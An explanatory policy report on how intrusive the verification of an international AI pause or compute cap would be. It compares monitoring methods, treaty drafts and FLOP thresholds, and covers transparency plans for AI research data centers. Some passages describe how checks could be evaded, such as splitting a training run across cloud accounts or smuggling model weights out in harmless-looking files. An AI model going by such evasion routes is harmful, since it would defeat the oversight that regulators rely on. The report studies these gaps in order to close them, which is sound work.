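# How Intrusive Would Verification of a Global AI Pause or Compute Cap Have to Be?

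## What would have to be verified, and what makes verification intrusive?

In arms control, verification means checking whether the other parties to an agreement are keeping it. Proposals to pause frontier AI development worldwide, or to cap the size of the models anyone may train, depend heavily on it. The most capable AI systems bring their owners a great deal of money and possibly a military advantage, so a government that stops while a rival continues in secret may lose something it cannot get back. No such agreement is in force, but ideas for verifying one range from looking at buildings in satellite images to questioning researchers about their work.

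### What a cap or a halt would limit

Training creates an AI model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well on its training data. Running the finished model, to answer a question or write a program, is called inference. Both use the same kinds of chips, often in the same buildings, so from the outside a data center serving customers looks a lot like one training the next model. Much of the difficulty of verification comes from this similarity.

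The usual measure of a training run is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the most powerful systems of that year at approximately 10²⁵ FLOP. For chips the common unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used data-center chip. FLOP measure the total computation in a run, while H100-equivalents measure how fast a set of chips can compute. If each H100 sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a plausible figure for a large run, 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 290,000 chip-days. Ten thousand chips would finish in a month and one thousand in under ten months. An inspector who has counted the chips at a site can therefore work out how quickly they could complete a forbidden run, but not whether one is under way.

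A compute cap is a legal limit on the FLOP used to train one model. Training below the limit stays legal, so inspectors have to establish how much computation each model took and whether several smaller jobs were parts of one large one. A halt bans the training that would advance frontier AI (a pause is a temporary halt). A halt can still allow inference, in which case inspectors have to determine whether a chip is being used for training or inference. Some proposals also ban research, part of which takes place in people's heads and notebooks, where inspectors can't detect it by counting chips.

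Wasil and colleagues focus on unauthorized data centers and training runs, and leave unauthorized inference to future work. This is a large omission for any halt that covers research, because any AI research by a trained model happens through inference.

The looser term "pacing", which became common in 2026, covers milder measures. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing power, that an independent auditor verify the figures, and that companies then shift capacity away from making models more capable. In their made-up example of a disclosure, 64% goes to capabilities research and 19% to serving customers. The auditor would have to verify the purpose of a computation, which is harder to determine from the machine than the amount.

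### States checking states, and states checking their own

Discussions of AI verification often conflate two tasks. The first is checking whether another state is keeping an agreement, as the United States and China would do with each other. The state being checked has an army, secrecy laws and control of its own borders, and nobody can subpoena it. The second is checking whether companies and residents on a government's own territory are following the rules. The government has courts, licences and police for this, and in some countries a constitution that restrains them. The risks also differ, because a foreign inspector may take military or commercial secrets, whereas a domestic regulator may misuse what it learns about its own citizens.

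A working agreement would need governments to check both their own companies and each other, and the second kind of checking depends on the first. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, describes this order for the more modest case of accident reports. Each government first needs domestic rules that make companies report serious incidents, and then the two must agree on a threshold for telling each other. The same order would apply to a compute cap, with far more at stake. China cannot credibly promise that no Chinese company exceeds the limit unless it is able to find out, and the United States would want to know whether the companies comply and whether the Chinese government is really checking.

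Verifying compliance for a domestic regulator is a different job from verifying it for a foreign government. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, published a plan in September 2026 that involves both, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Its first step is for AI companies to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Its third is coordination with authoritarian governments, where Amodei warns that compliance would be hard to verify. Employee-like access is about as deep as observation of a company can go, but it gives a foreign government no assurance unless that government trusts the evaluators. By contrast, a satellite picture is useful to a foreign intelligence service but of little interest to a local regulator who already has the building permit.

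There is disagreement over whether international coordination or domestic regulation should come first. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, earlier published a scenario in which international coordination precedes serious domestic regulation. In August 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues suggested in *How to pace the US frontier* that it may be better to start domestically and expand from there.

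### Five measures of intrusiveness

How intrusive verification is depends on at least five things: who is observed, what the observation reveals, how often it happens, what consent was given, and who receives the information. A method can do well on one of these and badly on another.

| Example | Who | What | How often | Consent | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite photograph | Everyone in the frame | Buildings, cooling equipment, heat | Each pass | None needed | The satellite's owner, or any buyer |
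| Electricity record | The site's operator; in a search, every large power user | Total consumption and its rhythm | Continuously, with a meter | The utility or host state; none if spies take it | Utility, then regulator or foreign agency |
| Cloud customer's job log | Each customer who rents chips | Account, chips, duration, perhaps code | Every job | Contract or law | Cloud provider, then auditor or government |
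| Interview with a researcher | One person, and the colleagues who come up | Anything the person knows | Occasionally | Employer and state; the employee's own is doubtful | Interviewer, perhaps employer and home government |

Satellite photographs can be taken without anyone's permission, but they are only mildly intrusive because they reveal so little about any individual. Wasil and colleagues think that commercial satellites, which can show details smaller than a metre, could pick out specialised cooling units and the movement of computing equipment, and that infrared images could show the heat. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, already uses satellite imagery to check what governments tell it. Who receives the images can matter more than what they show. Wasil and colleagues also cite the Open Nuclear Network, a non-state group that used commercial images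 to reveal new tunnelling at China's Lop Nur nuclear test site. A government may mind that sort of publicity more than a rival government keeping such images privately.

An analyst can roughly estimate how many operations a data center has performed by multiplying the energy it used by the number of operations its chips perform per unit of energy. The estimate is rough because the second number depends on the type of chip, how busy it is and how much power goes to cooling. Wasil and colleagues warn that such coarse measurements may catch only large violations and that nobody has proven the method in practice. Reading the meter of one known data center intrudes on hardly anyone, but to find an unknown one, the analyst has to search the records of smelters, factories and every other heavy user for a false description, and nearly all of those users have done nothing wrong.

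How intrusive the job log is depends almost entirely on who receives it. A cloud provider needs some record of who used what in order to send a bill. If the provider passes the same file to the customer's government, the customer has a new worry, and if the file reaches a rival state, the customer has a different one, even though nobody has collected any more data. Inspectors may not need the whole file. Wasil and colleagues describe chips with activity logs that would let an inspector confirm that only licensed code had run, but they also suggest limited access, enough to rule out a forbidden training run without showing what the chips were working on. Some policy already affects cloud customers. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts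 to steer China-US relations* (2026), a report in Chinese state media. A provider probably could not obey such rules without knowing who its customers are.

Interviews are probably the worst of the four methods for the person being questioned, although they are rare and each involves only one person and no equipment. Wasil and colleagues propose interviewing key staff during inspections of AI developers. They also propose regular in-person contact with employees, because a determined government could block would-be whistleblowers from reaching the inspectors. The questions have no natural limit, since one about a training run can lead to an unpublished method or to a colleague's doubts about the boss. A researcher whose employer and government have both agreed to the interview is hardly free to decline, and one who speaks frankly has to hope that the transcript stays confidential.

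### Does the standard classification match?

Wasil and colleagues sort their ten methods by whose cooperation each one needs.

- **National technical means**, which a state can use on its own: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence.
- **Access-dependent methods**, which need the suspected state's permission: inspections of data centers, of chip factories and of AI developers.
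- **Hardware-dependent methods**, which need rules agreed with the countries and companies that make the chips: tracking where chips are, and chips that report forbidden uses by themselves.

(A table in the paper's appendix has twelve entries, because it adds national intelligence services and splits chip-based reporting in two.)

The paper doesn't rank these classes from least to most intrusive, and its own remarks on invasiveness don't fit such a ranking. The first class includes both the mildest method on the list and some of the more aggressive ones. Wasil and colleagues call satellite imagery less intrusive, but they note that financial intelligence "may be disproportionately invasive" and that using national intelligence services can infringe on sovereignty, although neither needs permission from the state under suspicion.

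The order of the ladder is nearly reversed if intrusiveness is judged by lack of consent. A state can use national technical means without asking the country it monitors. Inspections reveal much more, and the paper calls them invasive too, with particular risks to trade secrets at chip factories and AI developers, but the host has agreed to them and can bargain over the terms. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia provided for 18 on-site inspections a year, with specific things to count. A government might well prefer that to a foreign agency reading its companies' bank transfers all year round. Some agreed inspections are more intrusive than New START's. START I, an earlier treaty, included continuous monitoring of certain facilities, and the Chemical Weapons Convention allows challenge inspections at short notice.

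Hardware methods are the hardest to rank by intrusiveness. Location tracking would cover every chip above some level of performance but reveal little besides its position. A self-reporting chip could send a report only when someone connected more chips together than the agreement allowed. Wasil and colleagues describe such methods as potentially privacy-preserving, but also say that they raise concerns about privacy, sovereignty and misuse. Both descriptions can be right, depending on the design. A chip that signals only a breach of an agreed limit reveals less than a visiting inspector would see, but one whose maker can secretly change what it reports may reveal anything. For now the choice between designs is partly hypothetical, since these methods need further research and the chips already in circulation lack them.

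The classification does track fairly well what each method can detect. A state can hope to learn from outside whether a large facility exists. But Wasil and colleagues concede that national technical means have limited ability to identify violations in software, which is where a training run differs from permitted work. A limit on buildings or chip numbers could rely on outside observation, while a cap on FLOP per model, or a ban only on training, requires checks inside the building or the chip. What the agreement forbids therefore determines much of how intrusive verification must be, before anyone chooses a method.

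Wasil and colleagues recommend combining verification methods because each has gaps that another can cover. Combining them also makes verification more intrusive. Customs files, bank records and job logs are each fairly narrow, but an inspector with all three could work out a company's plans in some detail.

### The situation in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026). The signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, asked the US government to support international work on technical and institutional tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They wanted the ability to slow down if it became necessary, not a pause. They did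 not agree on how to do this. The OpenAI researcher Joshua Achiam signed but hoped the governance tools would not become sprawling or excessive, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

Perrigo (2026), in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, reported in August that a small group of engineers was already developing tools that could make a slowdown possible. The same month, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues urged faster development of verification technology for parties that distrust each other, though they were unsure that pacing would do more good than harm. One of their criteria for any policy was that it should not create a regulatory apparatus that somebody is likely to misuse.

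Governments have moved much less. The United States and China agreed in May to hold a formal dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). On 25 September, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Donald Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence") and a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). By 11 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, was describing the dialogue as established. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange practices for testing models before release. On 20 November he said Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions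 should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

None of these commitments limits training or lets one side inspect the other. An incident channel scores very low on all five measures because each government chooses what to share. There is little sign of interest in going further. At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results may be close to the most the relationship can bear.

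Some people doubt that a slowdown requires an agreement with China. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable" and sets out principles for legislation instead. A day later, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, answered that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so an international deal is likely necessary. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind, or 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies could not closely follow American ones, and concludes that the United States could regulate alone without necessarily losing its lead. These positions conflict less than they seem to because they assume slowdowns of different lengths. A lead of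 about a year might cover a short delay, for which domestic policing would be enough, but not the many years Lifland has in mind. For a slowdown that long, the two governments would need some way of checking each other.

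## What monitoring do the published proposals ask for?

At least five published texts set out how governments could check each other's AI development. The oldest, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), is a complete draft treaty, including a hotline and yearly conferences in Geneva. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals made from 2023 on and recommends a conditional treaty, under which companies may keep training large models unless auditors find the risk unacceptable.

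Two more texts share most of their articles with each other. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that thinks superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe, published the first, a plan for a halt, in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, condenses the agreement's fifteen articles. The second text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It has the same limits on training but a different governing body.

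The last text, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), is a policy proposal written as a story in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. The AI Futures Project presents the policy, called Plan A, as a recommendation rather than a prediction.

| Proposal | What is limited | What must be declared | Who inspects | Researchers | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
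| Miotti | AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP; safety rules apply from 10²¹ | Amount and location of large concentrations of advanced chips | Independent evaluators, under a protocol still to be negotiated | Developers must report dangerous work; protection for whistleblowers | Until a new agency can build advanced AI safely; yearly review |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Development above a compute threshold, if the risk is unacceptable | Models, security and governance, for audit | A network of national AI Safety Institutes | Audits cover their employers' practices | Each pause depends on an audit |
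| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, post-training above 10²³, some research | Training runs above 10²²; chip clusters; chip production | A technical body, plus US and Chinese inspectors | Interviews, research controls, whistleblower channels | Potentially decades; review every three years |
| *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* | Same FLOP limits, some research | Training runs above 10²²; chip clusters | A new International Superintelligence Agency | Research controls | No end date in the ban |
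| AI Futures Project | The pace of progress and the abilities of new models | Nearly everything done in research data centers | US and Chinese auditors, and the public | A public log of their work on research computers | Gradual easing from 2040 |

### How low the limits are

MIRI's proposed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is well below the training compute that companies have already used. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, and anyone can download both models. MIRI cites an estimate that about 30 models, beginning with GPT-4, had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, which is ten times the limit. Under the ban, a company could not legally train GPT-4 again from scratch. Public data on training compute is patchy, so it is hard to know exactly how far the newest models exceed the limit.

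Monitoring would start at 10²² FLOP, a hundredth of the banned size. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, that is about 290 chip-days, which a hundred chips would finish in three days. A cluster of 16 H100s, which MIRI compares to the equipment of a well-funded university lab, would take 18 days. Inspectors would therefore deal with universities and start-ups as well as the famous companies. The limit in Miotti's treaty is lower still, at 10²¹ FLOP, which eight H100s would reach in less than four days. Above that limit, anyone "developing or using" a system has to show that they follow the safety rules, and a literal reading of "using" includes customers.

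Domestic thresholds have been much higher. Scholefield and colleagues list 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union's AI Act, and 10²⁶ in both the Biden administration's executive order and a California bill that the governor vetoed. The proposed international thresholds in their review run from 10²¹ to 10²⁵. Part of the gap is probably due to the thresholds' different purposes. A reporting threshold for the largest developers can rise as frontier training runs grow, whereas a ban has to stay below the scale of training that might be dangerous, which nobody knows. Scher and colleagues set their limits low for this reason. They add that better algorithms and data will make a model trained at 10²⁴ FLOP more capable by the time any agreement takes effect.

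The proposals also differ in how they count operations. Miotti defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers, but developers commonly train large models with shorter numbers, which are faster to process. On a strict reading, a run that used only 16-bit numbers would count as zero FLOP. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* avoids this problem by counting either the 16-bit equivalent or the total in whatever format the developer used, whichever is higher.

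### A training run under the MIRI agreement

Suppose a company wants to train a medical model from scratch with 5 × 10²³ FLOP, half the banned amount. Its chips are already in a declared facility, because the agreement requires monitoring of all but the smallest clusters. Before training starts, the company's government has to report the run to the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would coordinate the checks, and include the training code, the data and an estimate of the FLOP. Because the data may be confidential, the agency's staff can read it at the company's site, under supervision and with a log of what they opened.

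Before a monitored training run begins, a company needs approval from an American and a Chinese inspector on site. MIRI's account applies this rule in every member country, so a hospital in Canada or a university in Brazil would need both approvals. Once training begins, the technical body monitors it, can request data from the model at chosen checkpoints, and can pause the run if something alarms it. The body may also test new models, and it keeps the details of the results secret by default.

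Under the *Tentative Draft*, the company may go ahead if the agency doesn't reply within 30 days, but the agency can extend that deadline as often as it likes, and the government can only appeal. The agency also approves in advance a set of small changes that the company may make during training, and the company has to report each one it uses. Developers adjust training runs as they go, so approval of the original plan alone would soon be out of date. But the rule would also give the agency a fairly complete record of how the company works.

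The agency would normally keep that record to itself. But if it decides that a run broke the treaty, it has to give all member states enough information to judge for themselves. A wrongly accused company could lose its secrets to every member government before anyone cleared it.

The MIRI agreement also requires a facility to close if inspectors can't confirm that its chips are not doing prohibited training or research. This puts the burden of proof on the owner. It also lets an agreement start with imperfect tools, but a cloud provider that follows the rules might have to shut because the inspectors' equipment isn't good enough. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information through verification, losses to industry and "some pathways for authoritarian risk" among the drawbacks, but accept them because they think a race to superintelligence is worse.

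### Two seats or fifteen

An Executive Council oversees the technical body. In the MIRI agreement, it starts with two members, the United States and China, who decide by unanimous consent. They set the budget, appoint the technical body's director and can veto its decisions. In an emergency, the director alone can change a FLOP limit, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Scher and colleagues argue that a small council can respond faster, and expect it may later admit other states with power over AI development.

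The *Tentative Draft* gives the council 15 seats instead. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council holds one, and a conference of all the treaty's members elects the other ten, with one vote per state. Most decisions, including whether to approve a challenge inspection, require a simple majority.

These voting rules affect how much the monitoring can achieve. With two members and unanimity, China can block a surprise visit to a Chinese site and the United States can block one to an American site. The blocked country would then have to rely on its own intelligence services, which the MIRI agreement commits both countries to using. With 15 members and a majority vote, neither can block a visit alone. Inspections would be better in theory, but both governments would have to accept that other countries might outvote them on who enters their data centers, and the largest military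 powers don't often agree to that. The two-member version looks easier to sign, but two foreign governments would then control the monitoring of every other country.

Domestic agencies would do much of the monitoring in either case. The MIRI agreement would require each member to create or empower an agency that enforces the research restrictions on its own territory and documents compliance. The technical body would coordinate these agencies, so what the foreign inspectors learn would depend partly on how honestly each government monitors its own researchers.

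### Why existing models need their own rule

A cap that counts only new training would let companies further train models they already own, including those far above the cap. Suppose the cap is 10²⁴ FLOP, and a company has a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The cap would allow the company to train it further with 9 × 10²³ FLOP. The result could be stronger than the original model, and much stronger than anything a newcomer could legally build from scratch.

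Post-training is training that takes place after a model's first, general training. The MIRI agreement limits it to 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the limit for other training. The company in the example would be nine times over the post-training limit. Smaller adjustments remain legal, presumably so that owners can still fix faults or adapt a model to a particular use.

The *Tentative Draft* also counts any training of a model that existed before the treaty as post-training. Otherwise a developer could claim that the general training of an old model had never finished, and so use the larger allowance.

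Even so, the limit applies to each run. A hundred runs of 9 × 10²¹ FLOP on the same model add up to 9 × 10²³, which is forbidden, yet each is small enough to need no report. The draft defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", so an inspector might reasonably treat the hundred runs as one process, but only if the inspector knows that they all trained the same model. Enforcing the rule would therefore mean tracking which earlier model each run started from, as well as how much computation it used.

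Miotti's treaty is stricter about existing models. It bans developing, deploying, transferring, possessing or using systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, and the article makes no exception for those that already exist. GPT-4 would become illegal the day the treaty took effect, and so would every copy of DeepSeek-R1. Because people all over the world have downloaded DeepSeek-R1, nobody could fully enforce the ban without looking for files on private computers. The later drafts avoid this by letting people keep using existing models. Of the differences between the five texts, this one may matter most to people who have never trained a model.

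### Plan A's open research

The MIRI agreement restricts research and keeps what inspectors learn confidential, while Plan A lets research continue more slowly and makes nearly all of it public. Plan A's supplement, the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, gives as the main reason that poor regulation is a bigger worry than secret projects. Officials who want to know whether a new training method is dangerous now have to ask employees of the company they regulate. If the method were public, academics and rival companies could check the answer.

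In the plan there are two kinds of data center. Inference data centers only run approved models for customers. R&D data centers are for training and experiments, and companies still own them, but American and Chinese auditors, with monitoring devices, make sure that they record everything. The records go into three databases:

- an opaque one with the models' internal numbers (the weights), some training data and some settings, which no human can read directly;
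- an internal one with all the other material, including code and the AI systems' written reasoning, which people inside the site can read;
- a public one that logs everything going in or out and all the work that researchers do on the R&D computers.

Anyone can ask for something from the internal database, and it then becomes public. To stop people from smuggling out the weights, the plan limits all outgoing traffic to about one megabyte a second and auctions the right to use it. Sending out a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take more than eleven days even if it used all of that capacity. The public would also get a copy of everything sent out, which would make theft conspicuous, though a thief could still try to hide pieces of a model inside harmless-looking files.

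The authors argue that this would catch cheats better than a few overworked auditors could, because a company planning an illegal run can't predict what thousands of strangers will look for in the logs. It would also remove much of the reason to race, since a company that found a better algorithm would have to share it at once.

The drawback of public logs is that secret projects can read them too. The authors compared total transparency with two more closed versions and made what they call a very rough guess at how much algorithmic progress would leak from each. They put it at 67% under total transparency, rather than 100%, because some of the progress lies in datasets that stay hidden. Under filtered transparency, where auditors see everything but release only redacted reports, they expect 47%, because researchers come and go and remember what they have seen. The figure falls to 14% only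 if researchers must stay inside the data center and may not communicate with anyone outside. The authors say they aren't security experts, and the numbers deserve little weight. The reasoning is more persuasive, since people can carry an idea out in their heads. Keeping algorithms secret would take something close to confining the people who work on them, which is far more intrusive for those people than a public log.

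Users would lose some privacy as well. The plan allows companies to offer a service that keeps no record of conversations, but only for low-risk uses and with models behind the frontier. Companies would have to log work in dangerous areas, such as building robots or doing research relevant to engineered pandemics. Guards would carry those logs, along with some ordinary conversations, to the R&D data centers for safety researchers to study.

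ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, a Japanese report on the plan, gives its timetable. In 2029 the US and China agree to stop developing new models, while existing ones stay in use. By 2030 most of the world's countries have joined a consortium, which holds AI at about the level of the best human experts until 2035 and keeps a ceiling in place until 2039. A capability ceiling is harder to check than a FLOP limit because it requires testing what each model can do. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* says the initial pause lasts a couple of years, but the *Transparency Plan* puts the ban on compute-heavy research at about six months.

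The *Transparency Plan* suggests that declarations of computing power and physical inspections could be enough for that ban, without digital access to the computers, and it likens the arrangement to MIRI's proposal. The comparison seems to understate how intrusive MIRI's proposal is. MIRI would keep the chips running existing models and allow monitored training up to 10²⁴ FLOP, so inspectors would have to find out what the chips are doing, rather than just confirm that every large cluster stays switched off.

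### What the drafts leave for later

Miotti's treaty mostly contains promises to create monitoring. States report their own large concentrations of chips, and the reporting procedure must allow checks of declared sites and detection of secret ones, but the treaty doesn't explain how either would work. Member states promise to negotiate in good faith over visits by independent evaluators and the agency that would enforce the treaty. They also promise to develop and test plans for halting a forbidden run before it crosses the limit, or immediately after. Halting a run at that point would require a live count of the FLOP in every large run, which no article provides for.

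Scholefield and colleagues propose that the AI Safety Institutes, government bodies that test models, oversee audits of a company's models, security and governance, with the power to pause development. These auditors would learn more about a company than inspectors who only count its chips. But a company ordered to pause would have ample grounds to dispute the evidence behind the order. Scholefield and colleagues themselves report that nobody yet knows how to make tests of AI models valid, reliable and comprehensive, and they quote the UK institute's warning that its tests cannot certify a system as safe.

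Plan A has a similar gap between monitoring and decision-making. It describes the flow of information in more detail than any of the other texts, but *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, objects that it contains only half of a deal because it has no procedures for making decisions. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a friendlier essay, treats openness as the main way the regulation gets decided. That may work for factual questions, but publishing a log doesn't resolve a disagreement between the American and Chinese governments about whether the experiment it records is too dangerous.

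The MIRI agreement is stronger on enforcement. A state has five days to answer an inquiry, the Executive Council can arbitrate, and the possible consequences range from extra monitoring and sanctions to military action as a last resort. However, the council has only two members and must decide unanimously, so it would struggle to rule against either of them. MIRI expects governments to move toward the agreement in stages. They would first track chips domestically and share some information, then set up secure channels between senior officials and give advance notice of large training runs. The new US-China incident channel resembles the secure channels in the second stage, but it reveals much less than notice of a training run would.

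Even the MIRI agreement and the *Tentative Draft* are much clearer about what inspectors may demand than about the tools they would use. The MIRI agreement assigns its technical body to lead research into better ways of verifying chip use. The *Tentative Draft* leaves the details of monitoring a training run to an unwritten annex and describes many of its numbers as guesses that need further study. The definition of an AI chip, on which the declarations depend, also carries a note that an annex would have to make it more precise.

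## Is computing hardware a narrow and privacy-friendly thing to regulate?

Most of the drafts set their limits in FLOP and would enforce them by watching chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for this approach. It was written by nineteen researchers, five of them at OpenAI. Building an AI model takes data, algorithms, chips and skilled people, and the paper argues that chips are the easiest of these for a government to control, because of four properties.

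Chips are detectable, at least in large numbers. Training a frontier model takes thousands of them. The buildings that house them can cover several football fields, cost billions of dollars, and need permits and a large power supply. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only around 140 data centers had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023.

Chips are also excludable, which means whoever holds one can stop others from using it. A chip that is busy with one job can't do another, and its owner can always unplug it. A published algorithm is harder to control because anyone can easily copy it. The US government ran into this problem in the 1970s, when it tried and failed to restrict the RSA method of encryption.

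Inspectors can measure computing power by counting the chips and checking their speed, memory and connections. Very few companies can make the chips, which gives governments an obvious place to start tracking them. In 2020 TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced ones, and it relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

Sastry and colleagues rate each ingredient, and the finished model, on the four properties:

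| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| People | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

The ratings are judgments, but most are hard to dispute. For people, the paper adds a moral objection to the practical ones. A regulator can order a company to switch off a chip, but it would be wrong to do anything similar to a researcher, because privacy and freedom of thought and association rightly limit what a government may do to control talent.

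Excludability is less useful between countries than within one. A government can tell companies on its own territory whom they may serve, but it cannot control who uses chips in another country, where the owner or the owner's government decides.

### The privacy argument

A regulator can count the chips in a building without reading anything they process. Heim and Koessler (2024) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds* that a cloud provider can also confirm how much computation a customer used without seeing the design of the customer's model or its training data. Testing what a model can do, by contrast, may require access to those details.

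The other half of the argument is that few organizations own many of these chips. Sastry and colleagues estimate that in 2022 data-center AI chips were less than 1% of high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips produced. A government could register every one of them without registering phones, laptops or games consoles. Sastry and colleagues present an international chip registry only as one possible policy, and they disagree about which policies would be desirable. But the first safeguard they recommend is to exclude small-scale computing.

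They warn that governments could use hardware regulation to infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian rule, and that clumsy monitoring of what chips are doing could be disastrous for privacy. So the privacy argument for regulating hardware is strongest when regulators only count chips, and weakens as they try to learn more about what the chips are doing.

### A count of chips doesn't show what they do

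Sastry and colleagues concede that finding a data center doesn't reveal which AI models are inside. Learning that would require the owner to monitor the computers and report how customers use them. Most AI development takes place on rented chips, and the same data center may also serve a hospital analysing scans or a bank looking for fraud. Armies use such chips too, and Sastry and colleagues expect disclosure to be especially sensitive for military data centers.

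*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) treats locating chips and checking their use as separate tasks. (Scher is also the first author of MIRI's draft agreement.) Inspectors could start locating chips immediately if states let them in, since this takes little more than counting chips and installing cameras. Checking how the chips are used looks difficult, because Scher and Thiergart doubt that outside signs such as power consumption would be enough to tell training from other work if a government was trying to deceive the inspectors.

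Still, a count can rule out some violations. A customer who rents a hundred H100s for a day can perform about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP at the speed assumed earlier. That is less than a two-hundredth of the 10²⁴ FLOP that MIRI would allow, so nobody has to inspect the job to know that it didn't break the limit by itself. The same is true of a company that owns only a handful of chips.

### How few is few?

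The number of organizations a rule covers depends on its threshold. Sastry and colleagues defend the customer checks in the Biden administration's executive order by pointing out that the checks started at 10²⁶ FLOP, an amount of computing that would cost at least $100 million to rent. They say no consumer, university lab or start-up would buy that much.

The international proposals have much lower thresholds. Heim and Koessler put the cost of 10²⁶ FLOP at $70 million, on assumptions that they call rather optimistic. If the cost falls in proportion to the computation, their estimate implies:

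- about $700,000 for a run at MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP;
- about $7,000 at 10²², where MIRI's monitoring of training runs would begin;
- about $700 at 10²¹, where the safety rules in Miotti's treaty would begin.

Each figure would be about seven times higher with the rental price and efficiency that Sastry and colleagues assume. Even then, a run at MIRI's reporting threshold would cost around $50,000, which many university departments and small companies could afford. A privacy argument made for a threshold of 10²⁶ doesn't necessarily hold for one ten thousand times lower.

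Even a high threshold would soon cover many models if development continues. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects a median of 81 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 165 above 10²⁵.

The line between AI chips and ordinary ones is also not entirely clear. Sastry and colleagues admit that nothing fundamental prevents someone from training a model on many linked gaming chips, although they considered training spread that widely impractical in 2024. Scher and Thiergart warn that distributed training may force inspectors to monitor even relatively small data centers.

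### Identity checks on cloud customers

Since most developers rent their chips, a register of chip owners would mostly list cloud companies. To find out who is training a model, the regulator would need cloud companies to know who their customers are. Banks already have to verify their customers' identities under "know your customer" rules, and several proposals would extend these rules to cloud computing.

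The proposals usually exempt small customers from the checks. According to Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, the vetoed California bill would have required them only when a customer used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill. Sastry and colleagues think checks limited to large direct buyers would impose almost no privacy burden on consumers. This limited claim seems right, because cloud companies already hold names, billing addresses and card details, and a patient whose scan passes through a hospital's cloud account isn't the cloud company's customer.

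Any reporting threshold gives people a reason to stay below it. American businesses have to report cash payments above $10,000, and the rule counts related payments together because otherwise a customer could pay in instalments. A developer could likewise divide a training run among several accounts or cloud companies. Each company would see an ordinary customer, and only someone who compared the records could notice that the jobs were parts of one run.

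Seferis and Fist (2026) argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that this splitting can probably be caught. Their method assumes that fewer than ten cloud companies can host frontier training, that each company verifies its customers and keeps records of their jobs, and that the companies share information about large jobs with each other or with a central body. Much of the data is already in the companies' billing and maintenance records. Seferis and Fist see politics as the main challenge, because the United States, the European Union and China would have to agree on a common procedure.

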